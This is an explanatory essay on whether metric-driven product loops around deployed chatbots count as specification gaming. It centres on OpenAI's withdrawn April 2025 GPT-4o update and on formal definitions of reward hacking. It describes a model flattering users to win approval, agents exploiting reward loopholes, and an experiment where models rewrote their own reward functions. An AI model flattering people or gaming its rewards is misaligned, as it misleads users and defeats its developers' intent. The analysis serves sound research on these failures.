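# Whether metric-driven product loops around deployed models count as AI specification gaming

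## How product metrics tune a deployed model: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies that offer AI chatbots to the public keep changing them after release. They collect user ratings, count how often people come back, test altered versions on some users, and keep the versions that do well on these measures. This repeated cycle is called a metric-driven product loop. Sometimes the measurements improve while the product gets worse at its stated purpose. AI researchers call a similar failure in the systems they train specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of a task without achieving the intended outcome. Does a product loop that goes wrong in this way count as specification gaming by an AI system? And if something was gamed, was it the model that did it, the process that trained and selected the model, or the company that ran the process?

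In an unusually well documented case, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in late April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed almost anything they proposed. This behavior is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. By OpenAI's count, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

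### Four places where a metric can act

A language model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what text it produces for a given input. Once a company releases a version, its weights stay fixed until the next update, so a thumbs-down from a user does not immediately change the model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company shipped five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. A metric collected from users can influence the product through four routes: a reward signal, online learning, an A/B test with its launch gate, and a KPI.

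After training a model on large amounts of text, OpenAI fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses and then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update to the weights makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The rating combines several reward signals. OpenAI listed correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the response, and agreement with the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. It added that the choice and relative weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour at the end of training.

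An invented example shows how the weighting of reward signals can change which response training favours. Suppose a user presents a bad business plan, and the model can write either a candid response or a flattering one. The main signal scores the candid response 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while a signal built from users' thumbs ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a quarter of the total, the candid response scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.6, and training makes candour more likely. If it makes up half, the flattering response scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. The two responses score equally when the thumbs signal makes up about 43 per cent. A change in the weights alone can therefore make training favour flattery, even though nobody has asked for it.

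Online learning also changes the weights, but with far less delay. The company updates them repeatedly from data its current users are producing, so the model may change between morning and evening, and staff have little time to inspect a version before it goes live. OpenAI described a slower process for GPT-4o, in which it gathers feedback, runs a new round of training, reviews the resulting candidate and then releases it. The thumbs data came from users, but the weights did not change while those users were chatting. ChatGPT's memory feature can make it seem as if the weights change during use, because it lets the chatbot draw on a person's earlier conversations and adapt its responses to them over time. The feature does this by adding material to the model's input, which leaves the weights unchanged.

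In an A/B test, the company serves the version already in use, the reference version, to one randomly chosen group of users and a candidate version to another, then compares the two groups' metrics. The test doesn't change the weights of either version. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version. The test doesn't show why the version made a difference. A user may return the next day because the chatbot solved a problem or because it flattered them, and both visits count equally toward the return rate.

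The results go to a launch gate, the decision rule or meeting that determines whether a version is released or rejected. Choosing among several candidates at this stage is also a form of optimisation. A team that builds many versions and ships the one with the highest return rate pushes the product towards whatever raises return, even if no return data was used in training. The online post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* makes this argument about chatbot companies in general. In an August 2024 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o on the ground that experiments and qualitative feedback had shown that users tended to prefer it. The company admitted in the same entry that it could not yet tell users exactly how the responses differed.

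User metrics can also lead a company to change the settings around a model. The most important is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places before each conversation. In January 2026 OpenAI made a newer model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational by changing its system prompt. The same month it cut the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at two of its settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses.

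A key performance indicator (KPI) is a business number that managers expect a team to move. It influences what engineers try next, which projects get staff, and which results count as good news at the launch meeting. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI began using such numbers. In early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who had until then cared about whether a research demonstration impressed people, and who asked why it mattered whether anyone used the product. By April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become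 an important measure, and that October a company memo set a target for growth in daily users.

### OpenAI's account of the update

OpenAI's engineers built each GPT-4o update by testing many small adjustments independently, combining them into a single model and evaluating the result. The candidate improvements for April 2025 included fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. As part of the work on feedback, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It reasoned, sensibly enough, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

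OpenAI later wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that in combination they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believed that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable responses, had probably amplified the shift. The invented business-plan example shows one way this could happen. Two changes that each give a quarter of the total weight to approval-like signals would pass separate tests but together cross the tipping point. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether anything so simple happened in GPT-4o, because it gives no weights. The company also called its explanation an "early assessment". It was more cautious about the role of memory, which it had seen worsen sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

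Retellings often omit these qualifications. *Invisible Saboteurs (2025)*, a research paper on how sycophantic models mislead novices, attributes OpenAI's diagnosis to the thumbs signal alone, but OpenAI gave that signal as one example among several changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI was vaguer and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said it already used thumbs feedback when shaping its models, while its fuller account a few days later presented the thumbs reward signal as an addition. Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he was surprised OpenAI had apparently not used the data in this way before, since it had been collecting clicks for a couple of years. The two statements are compatible if earlier models learned from thumbs data by some other method, but OpenAI did not say so explicitly.

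OpenAI then reviewed the finished candidate. Results generally looked good on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions run without users. OpenAI said it treats these evaluations as a measurable proxy for usefulness. None of the evaluations used in the release decision specifically tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

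The A/B tests also looked good, and the small number of users who tried the candidate seemed to like it. This evidence had a weakness that OpenAI did not dwell on. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback had helped train the candidate, and the company also listed it among the metrics its A/B tests compare, along with preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, a test that counted approval would register the flattery as an improvement.

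The remaining check was by experienced staff, who talk to each model before launch in a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had to choose between a subjective warning and favourable numbers, and it says it launched because of the positive signals from users who had tried the model. It described that decision as "the wrong call".

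OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its release notes described a model that would be more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman had conceded by Saturday that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering people excessively. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which requires no retraining. The company said that this fixed much of the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took around 24 hours. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued during those days that a prompt cannot simply switch off sycophancy that training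 has put into the weights. OpenAI followed the prompt change with a full rollback, which fits his view, though the company did not give that as its reason.

### What employees told The New York Times

The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries described the same release in more detail. Engineers had created many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each from a slightly different recipe. OpenAI tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations with some of its users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had written only that users seemed to like the model. The newspaper's account links HH's success to how often users came back, which the product team was tracking, but neither account gives the size of the difference.

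The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. A team member told the reporters that HH seemed off to the team because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated the user too readily, in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. Both could be true if the Slack discussion ran alongside the formal review without becoming part of it, and OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing sycophancy risks in GPT-4o for some time. But in OpenAI's account, the people deciding on the launch weighed a vague unease against good results. If the employees are right, specialists had already identified the defect by name, and OpenAI still gave more weight to the metrics.

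The accounts also differ slightly on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that teams examined HH's components after the release and traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI's published explanation attributes the problem to several interacting changes. The newspaper may be reporting the same finding without the technical qualifications.

The version that OpenAI restored may also have been sycophantic, although OpenAI described it as having "more balanced behavior". OpenAI called this version GG internally and released it in late March, which matches an update that its release notes date to 27 March. Altman said publicly that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries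 took this to include GG. They reported that OpenAI went no further back because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. They also reported that as early as March, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

So the rollback removed the most conspicuously sycophantic version, but the version it restored may have been sycophantic too. If GG was the reference version for HH, which the order of the releases makes likely, the A/B test measured how users reacted to HH compared with a model that already flattered them too much. Sycophancy that the two versions shared would not have shown up in the results.

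### What has come out since

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal, gave a further reason: OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain. According to the same article, researchers had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to train updates to GPT-4o. The article describes GPT-4o updates in general, not HH specifically. If it is accurate, OpenAI used side-by-side preferences, as well as thumbs clicks, both to train versions and to compare them.

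OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes another attempt to trace a model's behaviour to its source. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models had mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. No failing evaluation had pointed to a particular change, and the habit grew across several generations of models before OpenAI looked for the cause. The company concluded that many small incentives shape a model's behaviour, and it traced the goblins to one of them. That diagnosis is closer to the newspaper's account of April 2025, which blamed a single cause, than to OpenAI's own, in which several changes added up, though it concerns a different habit in different models.

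Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects. Such records could show which numbers the people at the launch meeting had. In October eight states sued the company, alleging that it designs ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage users to trust it. No court had established the allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). OpenAI says GPT-5, which succeeded GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

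If anyone or anything gamed a specification in April 2025, it may have been the model, the training and selection process, or OpenAI itself. The model's weights came to produce flattery that earned high ratings without giving users the help that OpenAI said it intended. The training and selection process searched through possible behaviours, and then through candidate versions, for whatever scored well on the metrics. OpenAI's staff chose the metrics, heard a warning from their own testers and released the version with the better numbers.

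## What specification gaming means, and what its definitions leave open

Many AI researchers take their definition of specification gaming from a blog post by a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, engineers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which also left the bottom face high and was easier than picking the block up and placing it on the blue one.

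The definition applies here because three conditions hold. The specification, a height measurement, differed from the outcome the engineers intended, a stacked pair of blocks. The arm's behaviour satisfied the specification. And the red block never reached the blue one, so the intended outcome didn't happen. An arm that kept dropping the block would also have failed to stack it, but it would have earned no reward, so it wouldn't have been gaming the specification. Nor would an arm that earned the reward by stacking the blocks with some unexpected movement, because it would have achieved the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and Move 37, which astonished Go experts and helped the program AlphaGo beat a champion, at the other. They concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. The difference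 depends only on what somebody intended, and in a company it may be unclear whose intention counts.

In their post, Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly to cover "many aspects of the agent development process", including the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. They don't discuss launch metrics or A/B tests. But the rule a launch gate applies is also part of how a company develops a model, so it would be odd to count the training environment as specification and leave that rule out.

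They attribute the flipped block to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, which did what such algorithms are meant to do. They add that such behaviour is even a good sign to someone testing algorithms. In the standard account, then, identifying what gamed a specification doesn't settle who was at fault, because the arm did the gaming but the people who wrote the reward made the mistake.

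### How researchers use the term now

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, needed a definition they could score because they were testing language models in settings such as a customer-service chat where the model could withhold a rating link from angry customers. They count an action as gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. An evaluation function is any procedure that turns behaviour into a score, so thumbs ratings and return rates both qualify. Their definition no longer mentions an outcome, however, so an action can count as gaming even if nothing got worse as a result. Because the definition says "developers or users", it can also cover behaviour that the developers wanted and the users did not.

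The same researchers distinguish reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a flawed reward during training, from specification gaming at deployment, in which a finished model exploits a flaw in the task it is given. They list sycophancy among the well-documented forms of gaming at deployment. They also note that other researchers use "reward hacking" for both. The narrower sense of "reward hacking" is more useful for product loops, because a company can choose between finished versions at a launch gate without any reward signal.

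Most recent surveys define the term less strictly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) treats specification gaming as a synonym or close relative of reward hacking and counts sycophancy as one of its symptoms. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of anecdotes that Krakovna co-wrote, uses the two terms interchangeably for an agent finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method to prevent reward hacking, defines it as earning a high reward in a way the designer "would not want if they understood". That definition fits a launch that people approve because the numbers are good, without knowing what produced them.

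The published example closest to a product loop is in Grey and Segerie (2025), *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook that lists recommendation feeds as a case of specification gaming. In their account, the feeds were meant to help people find valuable content, but the specification was to maximise time spent, and the feeds came to promote polarising and emotionally charged posts because those kept people scrolling. Grey and Segerie offer this as an illustration and examine no particular platform. They write that "we" intended to enrich people's lives, but they don't show that any company running a feed had that intention. They still treat a business metric applied to a deployed system as an ordinary instance of specification gaming.

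### Hackable pairs of rewards

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they call the first formal definition of the term. Their definition uses the idea of a policy, a rule that sets how likely a system is to take each action in each situation. A chatbot version with fixed weights and a fixed system prompt is a policy. A true reward scores how well a policy does what the designer wants, and a proxy reward scores what the designer measures. Each policy has an average for each reward, called its expected proxy return, J₁, and its expected true return, J₂. "Return" here means accumulated reward, not users coming back to a product.

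The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains some pair of policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means that some switch from one policy to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Even a crude proxy can allow no such switch. Skalse and colleagues imagine a household robot whose owner cares equally about a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen. If the robot gets credit only for the attic and the bedroom, no switch that raises its credit makes the house worse overall. If it gets credit only for the attic, it earns more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

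As an example of a product loop, suppose a company runs a chatbot tutor and says its purpose is to help people learn. The company decides which release to launch based on the share of users who return the next day. It leaves learning out of the decision because measuring it takes longer, with a test before and after a month of use. The company can keep its current release, A, or replace it with B or C.

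| Version | Next-day return | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|
| A (current release) | 40% | 10 points |
| B | 42% | 11 points |
| C | 44% | 8 points |

Switching from A to B improves both numbers. Switching from B to C raises next-day return by two percentage points but lowers learners' test scores by three points. That one pair is enough to make the two measures hackable relative to these three versions. If the engineers had never built C, the measures would have been unhackable relative to A and B. Whether a metric is safe to use therefore depends partly on which versions a team has built, so the team can't judge its safety from the metric alone.

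Skalse and colleagues prove that whether a proxy can be hacked depends heavily on how many policies are being compared. For any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, some proxy differs from the true reward in a non-trivial way and still can't be hacked. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose their actions partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Choosing among three versions at a launch meeting is the finite case. Training moves through a continuous range of possible weights, so it is closer to the unrestricted case. A metric could therefore work well for choosing among a company's versions but be hacked when the company trains on it. The theorems assume a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action, so they suggest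 what may happen with a real product but don't prove it.

Hackability is a property of a pair of rewards and a set of policies, and it can hold even if no one has hacked anything. If the company in the example ships B because a teacher on the staff dislikes C, its two measures are still hackable, but its learners are better off. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and concede that their definition may be too strict. It also counts pairs of policies that optimisation would be very unlikely to reach.

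### Hacking relative to a reference version

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that would identify hacking when it happens, and they saw two gaps in earlier work. First, a definition should distinguish a reasonable proxy from a target that was never related to the goal. If a designer rewarded the opposite of what she wanted, things would get worse, but not because a reasonable proxy had failed. Second, a definition should set a threshold for how bad the result must be, because a merely mediocre result doesn't seem to count as hacking.

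They meet both needs by comparing the optimised policy with a base policy, which in a product loop would be the reference version. A measure counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy (J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)). They chose this threshold because a designer whose optimised policy falls below it might have done better to leave the system alone.

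Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the definition with a simulated motorway, where a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic and earn rewards for the average speed of all vehicles. Under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But when trained on speed alone, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The researchers found the same pattern in all five of their test environments, one of which was a language model trained on a learned model of human preferences. In that test, the median true reward fell from 16.37 under the base policy to 9.16 after unrestricted training on the proxy, though the "true" reward was itself an approximation from a larger and more robust preference model.

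The tutor's learners gain an average of 10 points under release A, the reference version, 11 under B and 8 under C. Choosing B therefore isn't reward hacking, but choosing C is if next-day return was a proxy for learning under A. Establishing that requires data on individual users of A, not just the three averages. Suppose the 40 per cent of A's users who came back the next day had gained 13 points on average and the rest had gained 8, for an overall average of 10. Coming back would then be a sign of learning under A. More people come back under C, but both groups might gain 8 points, in which case returning would no longer indicate anything about what they learned. If both groups had gained 10 points under A, return would never have been a proxy by this definition, and the company would have been tracking an irrelevant number.

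The two formal definitions can conflict. Suppose the company ships a fourth version, D, instead of B because D has a higher return rate. D has a return rate of 43 per cent and a learning gain of 10.5 points. B and D form a hackable pair, since switching from B to D raises the return rate and lowers learning. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, no hacking has taken place, because D still teaches more than A did.

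Their result also depends on the choice of reference version. If the company ships C, C becomes the reference. A successor with 46 per cent return and a gain of 8.5 points would then look harmless, although learners would still be worse off than with A. The same problem arises with GPT-4o, whose March 2025 version may already have been sycophantic. An analyst can choose an older reference, but the definition does not specify how old it should be.

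### Two readings of the same definition

Neither formal definition specifies who or what does the optimising. Skalse and colleagues define "optimising" as running any search process that yields a sequence of candidate policies and tends to move towards higher proxy reward. Their example is the standard training algorithm for neural networks. A team that builds several versions, ships the one with the best return rate and repeats the process is also running such a search. Laidlaw and colleagues require a policy "optimized for" the proxy, without saying by whom. Their experiments used reinforcement learning, but the inequality would be the same if a product manager had picked the policy from a list.

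In the ordinary wording, the agent or model does the exploiting. Krakovna and colleagues write of "the agent exploiting a loophole in the specification". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes reward hacking in almost the same words, and *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, attributes it to models that exploit unintended shortcuts. The choice between the formal and the ordinary wording hardly matters for a robot arm or a game-playing program, because a single algorithm trains a single agent and nobody else is looking for high scores. In a product loop, the people who build and select the versions are also looking for high scores, so the definition has two readings.

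The narrow reading of AI specification gaming requires the AI system itself to exploit the specification. The broad reading requires only that some optimisation over an AI system's behaviour satisfies the specification but misses the intended outcome.

Whether the two readings agree about version C depends on how the company made it. If the company used reinforcement learning with next-day return as the reward, and training favoured explanations that stop before the last step because learners came back for the rest, then version C is specification gaming by an AI system on both readings. The readings disagree if an employee instead added a line to the system prompt telling the model to end every lesson with a teaser for the next day's, and the company kept the change at the launch gate because return went up. On the narrow reading, the company may have gamed its own metric, but the AI system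 did not game anything because it was following an instruction. On the broad reading, the case still counts as specification gaming because people optimised the system's behaviour for return and learning suffered.

Much of the case for the narrow reading rests on why researchers want the term. Krakovna and colleagues worry that a very good algorithm can find an intricate way round a slightly wrong specification that a poorer algorithm would miss, so the problem grows as AI improves. The teaser in the system prompt is a trick marketers knew long before chatbots, and a more capable model wouldn't make people more likely to think of it. The narrow reading also keeps the term from spreading to every organisation with a target. Skalse and colleagues open their paper with universities that reject their best applicants to look more selective. They present this as optimising a proxy, but use the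 term "reward hacking" only for reinforcement learning.

Another argument for the narrow reading is that specification gaming should be detectable by testing the model. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, for example, measure how often a given model games its task. Two companies could release identical weights with identical prompts, one choosing that version for its return rate and the other for its low running costs. On the broad reading, only the first company would have a case of specification gaming, but no test of the model could distinguish it from the second.

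But if the narrow reading takes "exploiting" a loophole to require that a system recognise it as one, the classic examples no longer qualify. In a 2021 competition to play the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points and made no progress towards the goal of the game. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". The same is surely true of the arm that flipped the block. To include these examples, the narrow reading can require only that the system has learned behaviour that earns the score without achieving the intended goal.

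This weaker requirement helps the case for the broad reading. At any one moment, the robot arm's policy only produced movements. The training algorithm varied those movements and strengthened the ones that scored, and the flip would not have emerged without that search. So even in the standard example, much of the exploiting was done by a process outside the policy. A launch gate also keeps the variants that score, but it selects more slowly and from far fewer of them.

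Researchers already apply the term to selection alone. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same question, a separate reward model scores them, and the user sees the answer with the highest score. The language model's weights never change, and it writes each answer in the same way whether n is 2 or 200. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the result as reward hacking. It shows that, for a broad class of such methods, true quality inevitably rises and then declines as selection becomes stronger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n grew. A launch gate makes the same kind of selection, with candidate versions in place of answers and the return rate in place of the reward model's score.

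The analogy is imperfect because best-of-n selection is automatic, and one can fairly regard the reward model as part of the AI system. At a launch gate, people look at the numbers and can overrule them, as OpenAI's staff could have done in April 2025. The more freely people decide, the more their decision resembles ordinary management rather than a search for high scores. The broad reading is therefore strongest where people follow the metric almost mechanically, and anyone who adopts it would need to explain how much human judgement it takes before the process no longer counts as optimisation.

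Its defenders can also cite the older literature on evolutionary search, and Dharna and colleagues, who write that these failures "can occur in any objective-maximizing system". Their example supports a weaker claim, however. An image-translation network that had to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again hid a nearly invisible copy of each photograph inside the map, which let it reconstruct details that no real map would contain. This shows that gaming isn't confined to reinforcement learning. But the network had learned to hide the copies, so the narrow reading covers this case too.

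### Related failures

Goodhart's law is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. It applies to universities that chase ratings as well as to software. Grey and Segerie trace all specification gaming back to it. The law describes what tends to happen to a measure once it becomes a target, whereas specification gaming is the behaviour that raises the measure but misses its purpose. On the broad reading, a product loop that goes wrong is a case of Goodhart's law in which people or algorithms are optimising an AI system's behaviour.

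In reward tampering, an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, for example by altering the memory that stores it. Skalse and colleagues regard this as a special case of reward hacking. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of published experiments, treats tampering and specification gaming as related but distinct. In one of those experiments, language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions, though in fewer than one per cent of the trials in new environments. A chatbot that earns a thumbs-up by flattery leaves the rating system intact, so it hasn't tampered in this sense. Krakovna and colleagues extend the idea to a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach and so changes the preferences it is supposed to serve.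 A chatbot that gradually taught its users to prefer flattery would come close to that.

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the specification is right. Grey and Segerie distinguish between giving a system the wrong goal and the system failing to learn the right one. Suppose the tutoring company rewards measured learning and trains its model on beginners, who learn more when the tutor praises them. The model then praises advanced students too, who learn nothing from it. That behaviour would score poorly on measured learning, whereas in specification gaming the bad behaviour scores well. Wang and colleagues list the two problems together, but the problems need different fixes. A better metric wouldn't help the advanced students, but training the model on a wider range of students might.

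An ordinary bug usually satisfies no specification. If version C crashes, fewer people come back and fewer learn. A logging error that wrongly records some of C's users as having returned would make C win the test, but not because of anything the model did. Bugs and gaming overlap when optimisation exploits a bug. One simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed. Krakovna and colleagues count this as specification gaming and attribute it to the designers' false assumption about the physics. Dharna and colleagues treat exploited bugs as a separate category of reward hacking, but call its boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task. The logging error would become gaming once repeated rounds of training or selection began to favour whatever behaviour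 triggered it.

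## Whose specification, and whose intention

On either reading of the term, a product loop has gamed its specification only if it missed an outcome that somebody intended. A sceptic can reply that the loops people complain about missed nothing:

1. Specification gaming requires a gap between what the specification rewards and what somebody intended.
2. A company that sells a chatbot wants people to keep coming back to it.
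3. The company's specification rewards versions that people come back to.
4. So when a flattering version wins the test and people come back, the company has got what it intended.
5. So nothing gamed the specification. If the product is bad for its users, the company had a bad aim.

Calling an outcome "gaming" suggests that it surprised its makers, which excuses them if they wanted it. It also suggests the wrong repair, a more accurate metric, which a company that wants people hooked would use to hook them more efficiently. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that choosing what to optimise is already a value judgement. Their example is a social media advertiser who targets adverts to maximise engagement. Even if the calculation is flawless, the result may not be the best one for society.

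But the claim that the specification rewards return visits is only partly true of GPT-4o. OpenAI's new training signal counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, not return visits, so even a company that cared only about return visits would have been training on a proxy for them. Approval and return visits moved together with HH, the April version, but they might not in other cases.

The company may want people to come back because return visits lead to subscriptions, or because it takes them as a sign that the product works. If it wants lasting subscriptions, a version that raises next-day return in a test but embarrasses the company within days of launch hasn't delivered them. The sceptic's argument works only if the company wants return visits for their own sake, or if return visits reliably bring whatever else it wants.

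### Four parties with different aims

"The company" in the sceptic's argument is made up of people who want different things, and people outside it have aims for the product too. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) treat alignment as a relation between four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. They call an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party over another. In the case closest to a product loop, it favours the developer over the user, for instance by manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals. They warn that commercial aims can lead developers to build assistants that keep people engaged or dependent. They also warn that a company may over-optimise for users' preferences and produce something people like that does much less for their well-being than it could.

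On this account, an assistant that retains its users exactly as its developer planned is still misaligned if this causes them disproportionate harm. Even if the sceptic's argument is sound, it clears the company only of specification gaming. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that "disproportionate" needs defining, and they would draw the principles for this from a fair process of public deliberation. Misalignment in their sense is therefore a judgement about whose claims ought to count, whereas specification gaming is a narrower charge that depends on what the specification was for.

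The aims diverge widely at the invented tutoring company. Its founders say they want people to learn, but its managers have told the product team to raise next-day return. A learner wants to pass an exam in June, though tonight he would rather hear that he is ready for it. The public wants people who pass exams to know their subject. When the company replaces release A with release C, which raises next-day return and lowers learning, the product team hits its target. But the release fails by the founders' stated aim, and the learner will probably also consider it a failure in June.

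Missing some of these aims would not count as gaming. Krakovna and colleagues define an intended outcome as what the specification was meant to bring about, so it most naturally belongs to the people who set the specification. The founders qualify, but the product team's target is a harder case because the managers may have chosen it only as a means to something else. The learner qualifies if we follow Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues in counting users' intentions too.

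It is harder to say what the learner intends. Gabriel and colleagues point out that people's clicks are a poor guide to what benefits them, because preferences can be misinformed or harmful, or can adapt to circumstances. Users also disagree with one another. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that when OpenAI introduced the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. The public never set the tutor a task, so although it may have a good complaint about badly taught people with certificates, that complaint is about harm or misalignment rather than specification gaming.

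### What OpenAI intended

Outsiders can't observe a company's intention, but they can look at the rules it publishes, the targets it sets for its staff, what it tells customers, and what it does when it learns that the product fell short. Such evidence is stronger if it predates the outcome, and stronger still if the company gave something up to act on it.

The edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) in force when HH came out was dated 11 April, two weeks earlier. OpenAI wrote in it that the public text was "fully consistent with our intended model behavior". According to Georgetown Law, it explicitly included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their makers' published rules, therefore classes the April update as contrary to OpenAI's specification, by which it means the behaviour rules. In this report, those rules state an intended outcome,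 and the specification is what OpenAI actually scored, which included agreement with the Model Spec, thumbs clicks and launch metrics.

The rule is direct evidence of how OpenAI intended the model to behave, but publishing a rule is easy, and OpenAI admitted in the same document that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. Rules about how a model should talk also don't establish the purpose of the business, because a company could sincerely want candid answers but want growth more. One of the three goals at the start of the Model Spec is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm.

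OpenAI's internal targets give the sceptic more evidence. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI also missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. In December Sam Altman raised the alert to a "code red". Quartz reports that he wanted better personalisation, more speed, greater reliability and answers to a wider range of questions.

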